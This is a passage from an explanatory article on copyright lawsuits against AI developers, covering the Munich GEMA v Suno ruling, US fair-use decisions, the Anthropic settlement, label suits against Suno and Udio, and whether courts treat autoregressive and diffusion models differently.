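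The court ordered Suno to stop using the six works in training, storing them in the model, offering that model in Germany and distributing adaptations of them. The order also covers training in the United States, where Suno had trained the model, though Guadamuz doubts that an American court would enforce that part. The judgment isn't final, and OpenAI's appeal against the earlier judgment was still pending when GEMA announced its victory over Suno.

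### The cases in the United States

American courts have mostly dealt with fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In 2025, judges in separate lawsuits by authors against Anthropic and Meta held that training a language model can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors had presented convincing evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The Munich judges relied on this difference between the American cases and Suno's when they examined American law and rejected the company's fair-use defence.

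Better measurements might not have helped all of those authors. The models that Cooper and colleagues tested memorised hardly any of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. But when given longer openings, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another author in the dispute with Meta. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which one case decides the claims of many authors, suit claims about memorisation poorly.

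Anthropic later settled its case for about $1.5 billion. The settlement covers roughly 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and a court approved it in July 2026, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). The payment was for pirated copies the company had downloaded, so it isn't evidence of what its models memorised.

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its competitor Udio in June 2024. Their complaints used musical notation to compare Suno's output with Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", among other songs, and Udio's with Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". As in Munich, the claimants picked the examples, which therefore show that close imitations can occur but not how often.

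Several of these disputes have ended in licences. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Universal has a licensing agreement with Udio. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes Universal's and Sony's cases against Suno as still pending after the Munich ruling. It also reports that the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal in June 2026, alleging that the labels grant AI licences without informing or paying the musicians who played on the recordings.

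A settlement lets the companies avoid a public examination of how their models work. Suno's two-part design is on record because a court described it. Udio doesn't appear to have disclosed whether its model is autoregressive, diffusion or a hybrid, so its case can't count as evidence about any of these types.

### Have courts or regulators treated the two families differently?

So far, courts have not treated autoregressive and diffusion models differently as a matter of principle. The London court ruled for the developer of a diffusion model and the Munich court against the developer of an autoregressive one, but neither made the method of generation a legal test. In the Suno case, the Munich judges considered both methods and found them alike in the relevant respect, because in each the network always calculates the same result from identical inputs and chance enters only outside that calculation.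 They then applied one standard to the whole system.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, however the model generates its output. The Munich court added that meeting these duties doesn't replace a licence. In a case over Google's Gemini, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the court, but the court's judgment could replace the Munich court's approach throughout the EU.

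The way a company releases its model may matter more than how the model generates. If weights that contain a memorised novel count as a copy of it, everyone who publishes them distributes that copy. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B, which could mean a million infringing copies of *Harry Potter*. A company that keeps its weights private avoids that risk but still faces others. Suno lost in Munich partly because its model was stored on servers in Germany. The same reasoning would apply to a diffusion model if a claimant could show that it had memorised the work.
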